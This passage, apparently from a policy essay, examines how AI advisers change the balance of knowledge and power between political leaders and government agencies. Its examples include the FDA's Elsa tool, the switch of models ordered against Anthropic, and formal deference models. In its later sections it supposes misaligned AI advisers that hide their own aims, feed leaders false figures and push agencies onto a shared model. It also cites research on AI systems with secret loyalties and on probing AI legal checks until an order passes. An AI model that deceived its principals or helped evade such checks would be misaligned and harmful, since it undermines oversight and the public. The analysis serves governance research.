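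Early versions of Elsa could not search the FDA's files. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, one reviewer said the agency did not want engineers at Anthropic, whose model Elsa then used, to see those files. A new version gained access in May 2026, when the agency merged its application and submission data into one platform, HALO, and connected Elsa to it, according to the FDA announcement.

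Less is publicly known about central banks. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) cites research on language models for central banking from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Such research doesn't show whether any rate-setting committee relies on AI advice.

Government-wide contracts have spread the same few products across the federal government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed to deals that offered agencies OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for $1 each and Google's for 47 cents. Anthropic's offer also covered Congress and the courts. Such low prices make it easy for an agency to adopt AI, and to become dependent on a supplier that may charge much more later.

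### Who controls the models

The FDA's experience shows how little control an agency may have over its own AI. The consulting firm Deloitte built the FDA's AI tool, Elsa, on Anthropic's Claude, according to *FDA AI Review Tools*, a page by the consultancy Alvamed. On February 27, 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products (Clinical Leader, 2026).

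Within days, the Department of Health and Human Services cut off its employees' access to Claude. One FDA employee told NOTUS that this would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*). ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*, and the FDA began moving Elsa to Gemini. In *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, Chew and Yang (2026), two lawyers writing for drug companies, complained that the FDA made the change hastily and with little transparency.

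The FDA recovered fairly quickly, releasing the more capable version of Elsa less than three months later. But the president had changed the software behind its reviews without the agency's consent and for reasons unrelated to drugs. He replaced the model that every agency uses for advice with one order, whereas replacing an agency's human experts takes many separate dismissals and appointments, and people notice the departures.

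Suppliers also have power over agencies. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn that a provider could go bankrupt or lose interest in a product, and that a system a government can't do without could become a tool for blackmail. An agency that relies on such a system for its expertise therefore depends on a company as well as the president.

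### Whether AI has replaced the experts who left

Officials have said AI can help agencies do more with fewer people. Alvamed describes Elsa as a way to help the remaining FDA reviewers cope after thousands of departures. High usage figures don't show that Elsa has helped them, because a reviewer who uses it to summarize a document counts as a user whether or not the summary saves time.

The clearest reported gain is in office work. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, an FDA official said AI had made the agency 85 percent more efficient at answering public records requests, of which it gets about 12,000 a year. At the same event, the official in charge of food safety said he did not yet see how inspectors would use AI during an inspection.

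AI has taken over some of the departed experts' tasks, but it hasn't been shown to have replaced their judgment. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of drug reviews before and after the staff losses that would show whether AI made up for them. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, which suggests that its managers don't think software has filled the gap.

A leader can act on the claim that AI can do experts' work before anyone proves it. A president who believes AI can replace drug reviewers will immediately expect to lose less by dismissing them. If that belief is wrong, the harm will appear only later, when a bad drug reaches patients or a good one is delayed.

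### The argument that AI removes a check

Knowledge is only one reason leaders need officials. A leader who knows exactly what to do still needs people to do it, and those people can refuse, delay or tell a reporter. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would end this dependence. The systems might be openly loyal to the head of state, or have secret loyalties that someone built in and tests fail to find.

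*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process. States have treated people reasonably well partly because they need people's taxes, labor and cooperation. If AI supplies more of the labor and produces more of the wealth, governments have less reason to respond to citizens. Each step toward automation may look like a sensible way to save money, and a government that refuses to automate may fall behind one that does.

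*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Britain's central government handles about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year, and that 84 percent of them are highly automatable. The estimate is based on how routine the tasks look, without testing whether AI systems could do them. It also covers services such as passports and benefits, where officials rarely stand up to a prime minister. But those officials could refuse to use the services against the government's opponents, and automation would leave fewer people able to refuse.

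AI could shorten the delay in starting new work, since part of that delay comes from the need for skilled staff. It would also weaken an agency whose influence comes from carrying out its own plan better than it could carry out the leader's. In the earlier example based on Ting's model, the leader accepted a policy with a loss of 1.44 because the agency would have carried out the leader's plan badly, for a loss of 1.5. If AI could carry out the leader's plan with a loss of only 0.25, the agency would lose that influence.

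### Officials' judgment as a safeguard

Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies work partly because officials exercise moral judgment. In their account, a bureaucracy has to carry out the legislature's wishes faithfully and preserve the state's ability to serve the public over the long term. The second task depends on officials having different moral outlooks, because some will question an instruction or report abuse that others would accept. A government that gives this work to identical AI systems loses that variety.

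Variety among reviewers can make an improper order much less likely to pass. Suppose the order has to go through 20 officials, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of objecting publicly. The chance that nobody objects is about 12 percent. If one AI system reviews all 20 steps and has a 10 percent chance overall of objecting, the order passes 90 percent of the time. The true difference is probably smaller because real officials influence each other, but a leader's aides can also reword an order until the AI system accepts it.

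Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, builds a formal model around that last possibility. Governments can't use AI for official decisions unless they can check its output against the law, so they write standard criteria and keep records. Proposed actions either pass these criteria or get flagged for review. Many actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and for those the criteria determine the outcome.

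In Peterson's model, one government sets up this system and a later one inherits it, and the new leader may want to abuse power while appearing to follow the law. Before the system existed, a leader who wanted to turn a regulator against political opponents had to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively and give consistent reasons for doing so. Now the leader's staff can submit a request, see whether it passes, and revise it if it doesn't.

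In the model, clear standards and good records deter blatant violations, which is why governments adopt them. After that, making the system still more standardized and auditable can increase the danger, because it makes the boundary easier to learn. Peterson also finds that a temporary push for efficiency can have lasting effects, since later governments may struggle to undo the automation.

These results depend on the model's assumptions, and no government has tested them yet. But they apply especially to a captured leader. An AI adviser could try thousands of versions of an order, where a human aide might try a dozen, and recommend only the one that looks most ordinary.

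A well-designed AI system might also refuse some orders that officials would carry out, since officials usually presume that an order is lawful and may fear for their jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments use systems that follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. But the president can choose the supplier, as the order against Anthropic showed, and could replace a system that refused too often. Giving Congress or the courts a say in that choice would make it harder for the president to avoid such refusals.

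Schmitz and Bryson also think agencies can use AI safely if named people remain responsible for decisions, the staff who use it can check that it works, and it does not reduce the agency's ability to do either of its two tasks. Staff can only check that it works if the agency keeps people who could do the work themselves.

### What a model does not supply

An AI model can't predict from public information what only an agency's records reveal. The FDA holds confidential trial results, and bank supervisors hold loan records that are unavailable to outside models. Suppose the fisheries bureau's survey ships provide data that account for 0.7 of the variance in the fish stock. Without those data, even a very capable AI adviser can't get the leader's V below 0.7. The bureau with b = 0.8 therefore keeps its independence without any allies.

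An agency's private data protect it less against a president than against anyone else, because the president can order the agency to share them. In March 2025 Trump directed agencies to give officials he designated access to all unclassified records, and in June the Supreme Court let his cost-cutting team use Social Security data while a lawsuit continued. Merging an agency's files into one platform, as the FDA has done, makes its reviewers more productive but also makes the files easier to hand over.

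Collecting new information is harder to take away from agencies. Someone has to visit the factory, interview the household or sail the survey ship. An AI adviser depends on that work too, so if a leader closes the bureau, V may fall at first and then rise again as the data go out of date. People outside government also tell agencies things that appear nowhere else. Spangher and colleagues found that about 30 percent of commenters on proposed rules brought specialized knowledge, and that agencies often used their wording in the final rules.

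Knowledge doesn't give a leader the legal power to act on it. A president with a perfect forecast of inflation could still lower interest rates only by changing the votes on the Federal Reserve's committee. A commission that wants a new rule still has to go through the full rulemaking process, although AI could draft the documents much faster. In an ordinary department, these legal requirements protect the procedure more than the agency, because the president can appoint a head who will sign the rule.

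A model doesn't settle what government should aim for either. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine a state that uses AI to design taxes that reduce inequality. They conclude that science can provide ways to reach a goal but can't determine which goal to pursue, and that optimizing for one goal pushes out competing values. The leader and the fisheries bureau would still disagree about how many fish to leave in the sea even if both could predict the stock perfectly.

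Mökander and Schroeder see an advantage in this, because an AI system needs an explicit goal, and the public can debate a written goal. But leaders often give vague instructions, such as asking for a healthy fishing industry, and an AI adviser then has to turn them into a number. A misaligned adviser could hide its own aims in that step, which is a good reason for leaders to publish the targets they give to AI systems.

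Expertise is only part of an agency's reputation. Its procedural and moral standing also helps build the coalition that makes C large. A president with an excellent AI adviser still has to face the doctors, patients and companies that trust FDA approval. As technical skill becomes easier to get elsewhere, agencies will depend more on their allies. That will help agencies with broad support and hurt skilled ones that few people have heard of.

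### Agencies with AI of their own

Agencies can use AI to improve their own knowledge, which may cancel out the leader's gain, depending on how much each side has left to learn. If R is the variance that the agency can't predict, the leader's loss from deferring is b² + R, so the agency's advantage in knowledge is V minus R.

Before AI, a leader facing a bureau with b = 0.8, no allies and R = 0.3 loses 0.94 by deferring and 1 by acting alone, so the leader defers. If AI reduces both R and V by 0.3, the gap between the two losses stays the same and the leader still defers. If AI instead halves both R and V, the leader loses 0.79 by deferring and 0.5 by acting alone, so the leader overrules the bureau even though the bureau is now better at its job.

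The most expert agencies have the least to gain from AI, because R can't fall below zero, while a leader who starts out knowing little can gain a great deal. Equal access to AI will therefore tend to reduce an agency's advantage, unless the agency has data or experience that let it get more out of the same tools. Agencies that have lost many experts are an exception, since AI might restore some of the knowledge they used to have.

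Using AI can also reduce public support for an agency. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions made with or without AI. When the description emphasized efficiency, AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When it emphasized that nobody could understand the decisions, reverse the reliance on AI or challenge the results, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. These are reactions to short descriptions, and people who use a good AI service every day may feel differently. Such reactions could hurt an agency that depends on its reputation for fair procedure more than one valued mainly for its speed.

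Wuttke and colleagues also warn that relying on AI can erode an institution's own expertise until it can't easily go back to working without it. Gailmard and Patty's model suggests the same risk, since officials have less reason to spend years learning a subject if a leader can get a similar answer from a machine. The agency may then lose the people who could tell when the machine is wrong.

### When both sides use the same model

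An agency can check a leader's AI adviser only if its information comes from somewhere else. Suppose the true shock to the fish stock is 0.3, but a misaligned adviser tells the leader it is 1.8. The leader would cut the policy by 1.8, and the stock would end up 1.5 below the target. If the bureau's scientists report 0.3 from their own surveys, the leader can see that the figures conflict and ask why. If the scientists use the same AI model to analyze the surveys, they may report 1.8 as well, and the leader will take their agreement as confirmation.

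In the second case, deferring to the bureau wouldn't help, because it has the same false belief. Its staff could repeat the error even if they were loyal, experienced and fully protected by law. Congress and the courts might repeat it too if they used the same model to examine the policy.

Buying from several companies would reduce this risk but might not remove it. Spangher and colleagues found that most of the models they tested leaned the same way on proposed rules. The models' output overlapped most with the views of government and industry, matching as much as 68 percent of the government's claims but as little as 26 percent of labor unions'. Asking the models to take on different roles did not correct this. A president who consulted three such systems might mistake their shared leaning for independent agreement.

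A captured leader could also create this dependence unintentionally. An adviser aiming to move agencies onto its own model could recommend a single government-wide system to the leader, and could sensibly argue that one system costs less, is easier to secure and lets offices share their work. Officials would probably accept the new software, even if they would resist an order to change their findings.

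Agencies can keep an independent check on an AI system by having some staff analyze the original data before they see the system's answer, either without AI or with a model that the leader's office doesn't use. This costs money and will often look wasteful because the two answers will usually agree. Legally independent bodies can do this more easily if the law gives them control of their budgets, because they can then choose their own suppliers. An ordinary department would need Congress to fund the duplicate work and stop the president from canceling it as wasteful.
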